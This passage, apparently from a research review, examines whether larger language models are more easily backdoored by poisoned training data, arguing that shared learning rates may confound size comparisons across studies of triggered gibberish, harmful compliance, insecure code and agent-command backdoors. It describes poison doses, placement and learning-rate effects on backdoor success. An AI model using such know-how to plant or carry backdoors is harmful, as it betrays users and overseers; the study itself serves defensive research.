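The two limits are practically the same, so "20 times too low" is the wrong conclusion. This doesn't prove that the models were well trained, because real steps partly cancel out and five passes over the data at a low rate aren't equivalent to one pass at a high rate. O'Neill and colleagues also found that held-out loss gets worse after about two epochs, so the best rate for a five-epoch run could well be below 1e-3.

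Several other settings differ between the two studies, and they don't all push the same way:

- **Batch size.** Lee and colleagues found that the best LoRA rate rises in proportion to batch size. If that holds for very small batches, going from 16 to 4 would cut the best rate to a quarter. O'Neill and colleagues saw almost no dependence between 8 and 64. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) reports that the best rate first rises with batch size and then falls. All three results are compatible with a somewhat lower optimum at a batch size of 4.
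- **Rank and scaling.** Bowen and colleagues used a rank of 16, and O'Neill and colleagues used 64. According to Chen and colleagues, the lower rank would double the best rate if LoRA's scaling constant is the same at every rank, and leave it unchanged if the constant is one over the rank.
- **Compression.** Bowen and colleagues trained on 4-bit copies of the models. None of these sweeps shows how that changes the best rate.

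The gap matters less for the size trend than how much it differs between small and large models. Under Thinking Machines' formula, that difference depends on the model family.

The Harmful QA slope predicts a score difference of 0.14 between the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and the formula gives the small model a best learning rate 1.7 times the large one's. If this mismatch explained the whole difference, multiplying the small model's rate by 1.7 would raise its score by 0.14, or about 0.17 for each doubling of the rate.

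This effect is large but not implausible. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) cut the learning rate of a 3-billion-parameter model to a tenth, and attack success fell by 63 percentage points, an average of 19 points per halving. Their model, measure and type of poison were all different, so the comparison shows only that an effect of this size is possible.

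In the same calculation for Qwen 2, the slope predicts a score difference of 0.24 between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, but the best learning rate differs by a factor of only 1.14. For the learning rate alone to explain that difference, the score would have to rise by about 1.3 for each doubling of the rate, and the maximum score is 1. So if Qwen models follow the average trend, a mismatched learning rate can't be the main reason for the difference.

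Comparing slopes across model series would help test whether the learning rate drives the trend. If it does, the slope should be steep in the Llama series and nearly flat in the Qwen series. Bowen and colleagues plotted the results for each series but reported a separate slope only for Gemma 2. Estimating the other seven slopes would require no new training. The test depends on Thinking Machines' exponents, which are uncertain, and the slopes could differ for other reasons. Still, a clear upward slope in the Qwen series would be decent evidence that model size has an effect apart from the learning rate.

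The results by epoch can't replace a learning-rate sweep as a test of whether small models are merely slower to learn. If they were, more training should let them catch up, but the Harmful QA slope rises after the first epoch and then stays level. However, the learning rate falls linearly to zero, so the five epochs account for 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4% of the distance that the weights could travel. Small models therefore had little opportunity to catch up after the third epoch, when only 16% of that distance remained.

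In their limitations section, Bowen and colleagues discuss LoRA but not the learning rate. They think full fine-tuning is unlikely to give substantially different results, because LoRA often performs about as well and trains roughly the same proportion of the weights at each model size. That argument is about how much a model can learn, and it doesn't address how far each step moves the weights. Repeating the experiment with full fine-tuning at the same learning rate of 5e-5 would be informative partly because the rate would then be close to the optimum, which was about 3e-5 in Baseten's sweep.

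### Sample efficiency and answer quality

The main rival explanation is sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each example. Bowen and colleagues mention it as one possible reason for their trend, citing earlier findings that larger models are more sample-efficient. Wan and colleagues similarly suggest that a large model's ability to learn a new task from a few examples could also let it learn a harmful one.

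When all models are fine-tuned at the same low learning rate, a small model may learn less than a large one either because it is less sample-efficient or because it is under-trained at that rate. Training each model at its own best rate distinguishes these explanations, because only a gap caused by under-training should then shrink.

Experiments on harmless data give some support to the idea that larger models learn more from each example. When O'Neill and colleagues compared models at their best settings, larger ones reached lower loss on all four datasets and in both model families. But the lower loss may reflect what the larger models already knew rather than what they learned from the examples. Tripling the number of examples is a more direct test. When O'Neill and colleagues did this for Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, loss fell every time, but how much it fell depended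 mostly on the dataset, not the model. Over that fairly narrow range of sizes, there is little sign that larger models learn more from each extra example.

Bowen and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. They propose testing this by checking whether the size trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour. If it is equally strong for both, larger models may simply learn better and not be especially vulnerable to poisoning. However, this test would not rule out a mismatched learning rate, because under-training also slows the learning of harmless behaviour.

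Larger models could also score higher because the harmfulness score depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as on whether the model refuses. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a small and a large model both answer 60% of harmful requests, but the small model's answers score 0.5 on average and the large model's score 0.8. Their overall scores are then 0.30 and 0.48, although they are equally willing to help. These numbers are invented, but a gap of 0.18 would be a large part of the 0.24 in the regression.

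Subtracting each model's pre-fine-tuning score doesn't solve this. A model that refuses everything scores about zero, however good its answers would have been, so its ability affects the score only once it stops refusing.

Bowen and colleagues chose this kind of score because, they argue, misuse requires a model that both complies with harmful requests and is capable of carrying them out. The score is reasonable for predicting harm but less suitable for finding out whether larger models learn more from poison. Reporting the refusal rate separately would help.

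The scoring of Code Backdoor has a different problem. The earlier version of the paper gives this formula for answers that aren't refusals, before rescaling:

$$(\text{vulnerable} - 0.5) \times (\text{quality} - 3)$$

Here "vulnerable" is 0 or 1 and quality runs from 1 to 5. An excellent insecure answer and a terrible secure answer both score 1 (0.5 × 2 and −0.5 × −2). This contradicts the researchers' description, in which a useless answer scores 0. The formula may be a misprint, since the one for the political score has its sign reversed compared with the description. If the researchers used the formula as printed, differences in coding ability could distort the trend across model sizes in either direction.

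### Other fine-tuning studies with several sizes

Wan and colleagues compared three model sizes in 2023, and their mixed results partly motivated the larger experiment. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) and *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) also fine-tuned models of several sizes on poisoned data.

| Study | Model sizes | Poison | Learning rate | Effect of size |
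|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, misjudged tone | 770 million, 3 billion, 11 billion | 100 in about 5,000 examples | 1e-5, with no separate rates by size | Larger models more affected |
| Wan and colleagues, garbled output | Same | 5 to 20 examples in each poisoned task | No rate in the main text | Largest model less affected |
| Wen and colleagues | 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion | 300 added to 3,000 clean examples | Default of 5e-5, with no separate rates by size | None visible |
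| Sun and colleagues | 12 models, 2 to 32 billion | 10 added to 1,000 clean examples | Values in an appendix; the main text doesn't say whether sizes shared one | No consistent trend across all models |

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) also used one fine-tuning recipe for several model sizes, but did so to measure how much of an earlier poison persisted.

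Wan and colleagues worked with T5, an older family of language models from Google. In one experiment, they trained models to misjudge the tone of any text containing a trigger, then tested them on 13 classification tasks that were not in the training data. The 770-million-parameter model misclassified about 40% of the triggered texts, while the 3-billion- and 11-billion-parameter models misclassified nearly all of them. With a subtler kind of poison, the smallest model's rate was 24.8%, compared with 55.6% in the main result.

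The models were trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5. The paper gives no other learning rate for this comparison, so all three sizes probably used the same one. It is unknown whether that rate suited the smallest model. The larger models also needed fewer epochs to reach a given misclassification rate, which could mean either that they are more sample-efficient or that the smallest model was under-trained.

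In the other experiment, the poison made models produce garbled output on any kind of task when the trigger appeared. The smallest model's performance fell by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a low shared learning rate always made small models look resistant. But the training data covered 756 tasks instead of ten, so the runs may have been long enough for the smallest model to learn the poison even at a low rate.

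I wouldn't read much into the 12-point difference, because repeated runs of this attack sometimes varied far more. In one setting, with poison in 18 of the tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points. As Bowen and colleagues note, the study had only three models and no statistical analysis.

Wen and colleagues fully fine-tuned four Gemma 3 models for three epochs, and attack success was close to 100% at every size. The dose was too high to test whether larger models are more susceptible. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, even the smallest model learned the backdoor almost perfectly, so a larger model could hardly score higher. In a separate test with 90 poisoned examples, average attack success was 91.4%. Comparing the four sizes at that dose or below would have been more informative.

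The shared learning rate is less of a concern here. It was near the best full fine-tuning rate in Baseten's sweep, although that sweep didn't include Gemma 3. In any case, when every model scores at the maximum, no size effect can show up, whether it's real or caused by the learning rate.

**Sun and colleagues** left more room for a trend. They trained models to insert particular content into one kind of writing task, with no trigger. They conclude that vulnerability has no consistent relationship to size and that the design of the poisoned examples matters more. That is a fair summary across all 12 models, but it mixes five families. Comparing models within a family, as Bowen and colleagues did, gives a different picture:

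| Family | Model sizes, in billions of weights | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 38.4%, 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 3, 8 | 41.6%, 43.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 30.1%, 37.1%, 52.2%, 47.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 4, 8 | 33.7%, 46.5% |

Each figure is an average over 16 versions of the attack. Attack success again falls slightly with model size in Gemma 2, but rises in the other families, apart from a dip at the largest Qwen 2 model. In Qwen 2, it rises by 17.5 percentage points from 3 to 32 billion weights. The Harmful QA slope would predict a rise of about 15 points over the same range, although the two measures aren't equivalent.

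Sun and colleagues checked whether the chosen content appeared in the output, so larger models get no extra credit for writing well, which was a weakness of the larger experiment. A shared learning rate is also least likely to distort the Qwen figures, since the best rate hardly changes with size in Thinking Machines' Qwen sweeps. With so few models in each family, the results give only modest support to the susceptibility claim, but they are difficult to attribute to the learning rate.

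## Pretraining experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough to poison a model at every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models usually get more text in pretraining, so a fixed number of documents is a smaller share of their data, but this didn't make them harder to poison in these experiments.

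That seems to contradict the claim that larger models need fewer poisoned examples. Whether the two conflict depends partly on learning rates that the paper doesn't report.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that much text, which gave eight combinations of model size and amount of text. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and used three random seeds per dose, for a total of 72 models.

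The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is higher the harder a text is to predict, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text.

With 100 documents, the backdoor took hold at no size. With 250, it took hold at every size:

| Model size | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents seen when the backdoor emerged | Rise in perplexity late in training |
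|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The figures in the last two columns are approximate and come from charts in an account by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study. They show that "near-constant" is a fair but inexact description. The smallest model saw about 70% more poisoned documents than the 2-billion-parameter model before its backdoor emerged, and the effect was only about half as strong. There was no steady trend with size, though, because the 2-billion model responded before the two larger ones. With 500 poisoned documents, the differences mostly disappeared. The backdoor emerged at all four sizes after roughly 100 to 125 documents,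 and the final rises were between 355 and 460.

Once a model's output is gibberish, a further rise in perplexity means little, so the point at which the backdoor emerges is a better guide to susceptibility than the final perplexity.

### Size and clean data grow together

The 13-billion model had about 22 times the weights of the smallest model and also 22 times the clean text. A constant count could mean that neither of these matters. It could also mean that the extra text dilutes the poison while the extra size makes the model more sensitive to it, and that the two effects cancel out. Suppose the number of documents needed, $k$, follows

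$$k = c \, N^{-a} D^{b}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of clean text and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ sets how strongly size lowers the count, and $b$ sets how strongly clean text raises it. In the main runs $D$ was always about 20 times $N$, so $k$ was proportional to $N^{b-a}$. A constant count shows only that $a$ and $b$ are about equal.

The runs with half and double the text isolate the effect of $D$ because they change it fourfold without changing $N$. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor emerged after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents for all three amounts of text. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it emerged after roughly 100 to 200. These results imply that $b$ is near zero, and if $a$ equals $b$, model size doesn't matter much either.

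These ranges are wide, however. If four times as much text raised the required count by half, which could easily go unnoticed in such noisy curves, $b$ would be about 0.29. If $a$ had the same value as $b$, a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 2.5 times fewer poisoned documents than a 600-million-parameter one trained on the same text. The experiment is good evidence against a strong effect of size on this backdoor, but not against a moderate one. It also has no half-data or double-data runs for the two larger models.

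Souly and colleagues favour the view that the effects cancel out. They argue that their results agree with those of Bowen and colleagues, because the same number of poisoned documents compromised larger models even though it was a smaller share of their data. This implies that larger models are easier to poison only if clean data weakens the poison at least a little, and they have little evidence that it does. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed. According to a formula they fitted to those runs, 80% attack success takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and 34 in the largest.

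Clean text may dilute a backdoor so little because it almost never contains the trigger, and therefore rarely trains the model to respond differently to it. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theory, based on a toy model, that is consistent with a backdoor requiring a nearly constant number of poisoned documents.

The number of poisoned documents isn't the only factor, even for a single model. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues found that installing the backdoor required more poisoned examples when they packed many of them into each batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. If so, the learning rate should also matter.

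### The missing learning rates

The paper doesn't give learning rates for the 72 runs, so it's unclear whether they show the effect of model size under a fixed training recipe or under one tuned for each size.

Developers often lower the learning rate for larger models in pretraining. If Souly and colleagues did so, their runs come close to testing each model at a learning rate suited to its size, and under those conditions size makes little difference. Size could still matter at a shared rate. In their fine-tuning tests on single models, a lower learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed. A large model that needs as many poisoned documents as a small one despite a lower rate would therefore probably need fewer if both used the same rate. That would reconcile the near-constant count with the trend that Bowen and colleagues found in models trained with one recipe.

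If all four sizes shared one learning rate, it could not have been the best rate for each under the pretraining law from Li and colleagues, which puts the best rate for the 13-billion model on its training text about 3.5 times lower than the best rate for the 600-million model. A shared rate below both would under-train the small model more. At suitable rates, the small model would then need fewer poisoned documents than it did here, and the required number would rise with model size, which is the opposite of the susceptibility claim. The late, weak response of the smallest model to 250 documents fits this explanation, but the early response of the 2-billion model doesn't. If the shared rate was too high for the larger models, the bias could be in either direction.

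Publishing the training settings would show which case applies, with no new training.

The same paper gives a good example of separating the learning rate from another variable. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that has already seen more clean text is harder to poison. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers saved checkpoints (copies of the model) throughout pretraining. They took the checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 batches and trained each on ten batches of entirely poisoned text. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German.

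Pythia's learning rate falls during the later part of pretraining, so at their original rates, the checkpoints would have differed in both learning rate and the amount of clean text they had seen. The earliest had seen the least clean text and would have trained at the highest rate. Souly and colleagues therefore first trained all three at the same low rate, taken from near the end of pretraining. Each checkpoint reached high attack success after four batches. When they repeated the test at the original rates, the backdoor took about as many batches to learn, although the results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

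Both versions produced the same result, so the learning rate probably wasn't masking an effect of earlier clean text. A comparison of model sizes could use the same design, with one set of runs at a shared rate and another at each model's own rate, but it would need a much lower dose. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences, so four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned sequences in a row. At that dose, a fairly large difference in sensitivity might shift the result by only a batch or so.

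### Constant count and constant rate

The findings appear to conflict partly because some researchers hold the number of poisoned documents constant and others hold the poisoning rate constant. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens. The same rate in the 13-billion-parameter model's data would be about 5,400 documents. If a constant number is enough, comparing models at an equal rate exposes the larger one to far more poisoned documents than are needed to backdoor it, which may make it look more susceptible.

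*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* pretrained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on about 40 tokens per weight. The poison favoured one company over a competitor and used no trigger. The paper measured how much more often each poisoned model preferred that company than a clean model of the same size did. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, this difference grew from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model had also seen 20 times as much poison as the smallest, so the increase isn't clear evidence of an effect of size.

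The experiment used three poisoning rates, so some of its small and large models saw similar amounts of poison:

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Shift (points) | Larger model | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million weights, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million weights, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million weights, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion weights, 0.001% | 11.2 |
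| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million weights, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million weights, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.2 to 6.0 million | 150 million weights, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion weights, 0.01% | 18.7 |

The size trend disappears in these pairs. The larger model had roughly ten times the weights and ten times the clean text, yet it shifted slightly more in one pair and less in the other three. This supports the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, and extends it to smaller models and a different kind of poison. But the result has the same weaknesses as the original. Model size and the amount of clean text again increase together, and the paper gives a learning rate only for the fine-tuning that followed.

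*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number and proportion of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on one 4-billion-parameter model, and also found that the number mattered more. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed number of poisoned ones can even strengthen a backdoor in fine-tuning.

The rate does matter for other effects of training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same passages into 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of text and pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on each. The models memorised a passage less well when it was a smaller share of the text. They could also forget passages that stopped appearing, which may be why dilution matters more for memorising exact wording than for learning a simple response to a trigger. In the pretraining runs in *A Solvable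 Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), performance on clean text got worse as the poisoning rate rose, and larger models were more sensitive. The paper didn't test backdoors.

The two claims about poisoning conflict only if "more susceptible" means that a larger model needs fewer poisoned documents when the clean data is the same and each model trains at a suitable learning rate. Producing gibberish takes no skill, so a larger model's greater ability gives it little advantage in learning a backdoor that triggers gibberish. The success of a backdoor that requires competent behaviour could depend much more on model size.

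### A harder backdoor

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a harmful command. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, with poison making up 0.1%, so the number of poisoned documents, the poisoning rate and the clean data were the same for each. Souly and colleagues did not compare model sizes with all three held equal.

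A freshly pretrained model can't yet act as an agent, so the researchers measured the backdoor mainly after clean fine-tuning and further training. They counted a test prompt as a success if the harmful command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. For the more effective of their two triggers and two kinds of poisoned document, the results were:

| Model size | Attack success | Range over three seeds | Success per single attempt |
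|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

This is the strongest sign of a size effect in pretraining, but all three models shared a peak learning rate of 0.001. By the law from Li and colleagues, that is about 0.4 times the loss-optimal rate for the smallest model, 0.9 times for the middle one and 1.6 times for the largest. The smallest model was probably under-trained, which would exaggerate the trend. Under-training is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two larger models, since neither was far below its loss-optimal rate. But a rate above the loss-optimal one might help a model learn poison, so the learning rate could also have contributed to that gap. The shared fine-tuning rate of 4e-5 is less of a concern because it was close to the best rate for Qwen3 models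 of every size in Baseten's sweep.

Hu and colleagues also tried fixed counts, with 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens of text for the three sizes. With 250 documents, attack success was 0% at every size, so the figure from the gibberish backdoor doesn't apply to this one. With 50,000 documents and the less effective trigger, success was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run. The 20.8% is more than twice the best result from three runs of the same model on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many poisoned documents. Results this noisy can't establish how the required count changes with model size.

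## Experiments that change the learning rate and hold the model fixed

To work out how much of a gap between model sizes comes from the learning rate, we need to know how strongly the rate affects poisoning in a single model. Two research teams have tested this, and both found that poison works less well at lower rates. Only one of their tests gives enough detail to estimate the possible bias in a size comparison. By that estimate, a shared learning rate could make a very large Llama model appear to need a bit more than half as many poisoned examples as a small one, but would make almost no difference for Qwen models.

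### Lower rates need more poison

Souly and colleagues ran the first of their two tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, implanting a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Each run used 10,000 examples, a batch size of 32 and one epoch, or about 313 steps. They varied the learning rate between runs and kept it constant within each one. Attacks could reach high success at a range of learning rates, but lower rates required more poisoned examples. They show this in a graph but don't state how many were needed at each rate.

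In their second test, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service on 1,000 question-answer pairs, with a backdoor that made the model answer in German. The researchers point out that success at this depends little on how capable the model is, which makes it convenient to measure. They used a batch size of 1 and a single epoch, and tried 0 to 180 poisoned examples in steps of ten. OpenAI's service has a learning-rate multiplier, which scales a base rate that the company doesn't publish. It took 20 poisoned examples to raise attack success above 80% with the multiplier at 16, and 90 with the multiplier at 1.

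The learning rate alone changed the required count by a factor of 4.5. Anyone comparing two different models at those two settings could have mistaken this for a difference between the models. Souly and colleagues faced a similar problem when GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama for the harmful-request backdoor. They couldn't tell whether the cause was model size, the learning rate or its schedule, or a different fine-tuning method such as LoRA.

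Cutting the learning rate to one sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples the model needed from 20 to 90. If the number depended only on how far the weights could move on those examples, it would have risen 16-fold, to 320. One possible reason for the smaller increase is that each new example shows the backdoor in a different context, which a larger step on an old example doesn't do.

### Poison suffers more than ordinary learning

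Wan and colleagues tested a lower learning rate as a defence. They cut the rate for their 3-billion-parameter T5 model from 1e-5 to 1e-6 and still trained it for ten epochs. The share of triggered texts that it misclassified fell from 92.8% to 29.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 8.0%. Stopping after two epochs at the original rate had a similar effect. The model misclassified 21.4% of triggered texts, and its accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten epochs.

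Wan and colleagues explain this by noting that poisoned examples are outliers in the training data, so the model learns them later than ordinary ones. In a size comparison, a small model can therefore be close to its best accuracy on clean tasks and still be far from having learned the poison. Even if a shared learning rate lowers every model's accuracy only slightly, it could still have a large effect on attack success.

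These two results also suggest that repetition has an effect apart from how far the weights can move. If the learning rate was constant within each run, the weights could move only half as far in ten epochs at a tenth of the rate as in two epochs at the full rate. Yet the poison was slightly more effective after the ten slow epochs. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with the GPT-3.5 result, where extra examples also made up for much of the reduction in step size.

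### When poison arrives too late

The learning rate also changes within most training runs. Souly and colleagues repeated their Llama experiments with a rate that decreased linearly from 5e-5. The results were similar to those at a constant rate when the poisoned examples were spread randomly through the data, but the attack failed when the poisoned examples all came last.

At a constant learning rate, poison at the end of training worked well as long as there were at least 100 poisoned examples, so late placement wasn't the problem in itself. The researchers blame the small learning rate at the end of the schedule, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. Each poisoned example was paired with a refusal of a harmful request, so 100 poisoned examples took up the last 200 places in a dataset of 10,000, or 2% of the run. If the schedule ended at zero, the average rate over those examples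 was about 5e-7, a hundredth of the constant rate.

Shuffling the data reduces this problem, but the position of each poisoned example is still random. In a one-epoch run where the learning rate decays linearly to zero, a poisoned example nine tenths of the way through gets a tenth of the starting rate. If there are only a few poisoned examples, the shuffle could noticeably change the result.

### Safety loss from ordinary data

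Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, and this too depends on the learning rate. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports what happened when Llama-2-7b-Chat was trained for one epoch on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions. Before training, GPT-4 judged 0.3% of the model's answers to harmful requests to be highly harmful. Afterwards the figures were:

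| Batch size | Learning rate 2e-5 | Learning rate 5e-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

Raising the learning rate 2.5-fold roughly doubled the share of highly harmful answers at every batch size. Longer training did not have the same effect, as the share was 16.1% after one epoch, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. But Wan and colleagues' poison became much more effective with more epochs, so the two kinds of harm probably develop differently.

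Later results are consistent with this. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 5e-5.

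In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. Raising the LoRA learning rate from 2e-5 to 2e-4 substantially increased the loss of safety in all three models on most tasks, but it also generally improved task accuracy. A developer who tunes the rate for accuracy would therefore tend to choose the less safe setting. The model's initial safety also mattered. The Mistral model, which was the least safe before training, lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate.

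A shared learning rate could therefore distort the Harmful QA results of Bowen and colleagues in a second way, since their datasets were at least 98% harmless text. If their rate was relatively low for the small Llama models, those models would have learned less from the poison and also lost less of their safety training when fine-tuned on the harmless text.

### Estimating the bias in poison count

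The GPT-3.5 test can be combined with estimates of how the best learning rate changes with size. None of the papers makes this calculation, and it depends on several uncertain assumptions. It starts by supposing that the required poison count $k$ follows a power of the learning rate $\eta$:

$$k \propto \eta^{-s}, \qquad s = \frac{\ln(90/20)}{\ln 16} \approx 0.54$$

Now take two models that would need the same number of poisoned examples if each trained at its own loss-optimal rate $\eta^*$. At a shared rate below both optima, the smaller model is further below its own, so it needs more poison. The ratio of the two counts is

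$$\frac{k_{\text{small}}}{k_{\text{large}}} = \left(\frac{\eta^*_{\text{small}}}{\eta^*_{\text{large}}}\right)^{0.54}$$

The ratios of best rates in the table come from Thinking Machines' formula.

| Family and hidden sizes | Ratio of best rates | How many times fewer examples the larger model appears to need | Range allowed by testing in steps of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2,048 and 8,192 | 2.95 | 1.8 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
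| Llama, 4,096 and 8,192 | 1.72 | 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Qwen, 1,536 and 8,192 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.07 to 1.11 |

In the first row, if the larger model needed 50 poisoned examples at the shared learning rate, the smaller one would need about 90, even though size itself had no effect.

The last column is there because Souly and colleagues tested counts only in steps of ten. One true threshold could have been anywhere from just above 10 to 20 and the other anywhere from just above 80 to 90, which puts the exponent between 0.50 and 0.79. Random variation widens this range further. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports 30 fine-tuning runs with 15 to 24 poisoned examples, three runs at each count. Average attack success was 79% with 21 examples, 69% with 22 and 92% with 23, partly because some random selections of examples worked much better than others. An error of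 two or three examples affects the exponent much more at a threshold of 20 than at 90.

### How far to trust the estimate

The exponent comes from one closed model, trained by a method that OpenAI hasn't published. Because the base rate is also unknown, we can't tell whether multipliers of 1 to 16 put the learning rate below, near or above the model's loss-optimal rate. The comparisons between model sizes could involve a steeper or flatter part of the curve than these multipliers did.

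Two endpoints can't show that the relationship is a power law. Souly and colleagues' main GPT-3.5 experiments provide a rough check between them, because they used a multiplier of 2. The power law predicts that this setting needs about 62 poisoned examples, and the observed thresholds were between 50 and 90. But that range is also consistent with very different curves. If the whole change happened between multipliers of 2 and 8, for example, the exponent would be about 1.1 there and zero elsewhere. The widest Llama comparison could then have a bias as large as 3.2-fold, or no bias.

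Two other results from the same paper suggest that the learning rate has a weaker effect. The linear schedule halved the average learning rate in the Llama experiments, which should have raised the required count by almost half, but the results with randomly placed poison were similar. An early checkpoint of Pythia also needed about as many poisoned batches at its original learning rate as at one several times lower, though by the power law the higher rate should have at least halved the number. Neither result is conclusive, because a schedule also changes when the learning happens, and counting poison in whole batches is very coarse.

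Applying findings about learning rate to model size also requires assuming that two models trained at the same fraction of their loss-optimal rates learn poison equally well. Nobody has tested this. Wan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, because they show that poison and ordinary data can respond quite differently to the same change in rate.

The formula's exponents are also uncertain. If the best LoRA learning rate is the same at every model size, as O'Neill and colleagues found for models of up to 32 billion parameters, the estimated bias disappears.

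The number of poisoned examples needed in one dataset is also not a reliable guide to the number needed in another. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference, but Clarke and colleagues found a counterexample. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never showed the hidden behaviour, but when they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the behaviour appeared on 72% of triggered prompts. Extra training steps on the poisoned examples alone did not produce it. In a case like this, the contrast between poisoned and clean data matters more than a moderate change in the number of poisoned examples, and the GPT-3.5 exponent may not apply.

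### What it could explain

Bowen and colleagues compared scores at equal doses, so we need to convert the estimate into a difference in dose. A model that needs 1.3 times as many examples would behave roughly as if it had received 75 poisoned examples instead of 100. This figure applies to their Llama models, the smallest of which have 7 or 8 billion weights and a hidden size of 4,096.

Runs with 25, 50, 75 and 100 poisoned examples already exist, so the learning-rate explanation can be checked without new training. If the learning rate explains the whole difference between the Llama 3.1 models, the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 75 poisoned examples should score about the same as the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100. If the larger model still scores higher with only 25 or 50, a learning-rate mismatch of the estimated size is too small to explain the gap. Refusal rates would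 again be a cleaner measure than the scores.

For Qwen, the same calculation turns 100 poisoned examples into about 93. It is very hard to see how such a small difference could produce a large size trend, or the rise in attack success that Sun and colleagues found between Qwen models with 3 billion and 32 billion weights. With ten poisoned examples per model, the bias would be equivalent to less than one example.

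The formula doesn't cover Gemma, so no comparable estimate is possible for it. The formula doesn't cover T5 either, but Wan and colleagues' learning-rate test allows a rough estimate. At the same dose, their 770-million-parameter model misclassified about 40% of triggered texts and their 3-billion-parameter model 92.8%. If the larger model's share follows a straight line between its results at 1e-5 and 1e-6, with the learning rate on a logarithmic scale, it would fall to 40% at about one seventh of the original learning rate. The two models have hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, so even if the best learning rate falls in proportion to width, it differs only by a factor of two. On the same line, halving the learning rate lowers the share by 19 points, about a third of the 53-point gap. The rest would need another explanation, such as the larger model learning more from each example.

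## Backdoor removal experiments on small and large models

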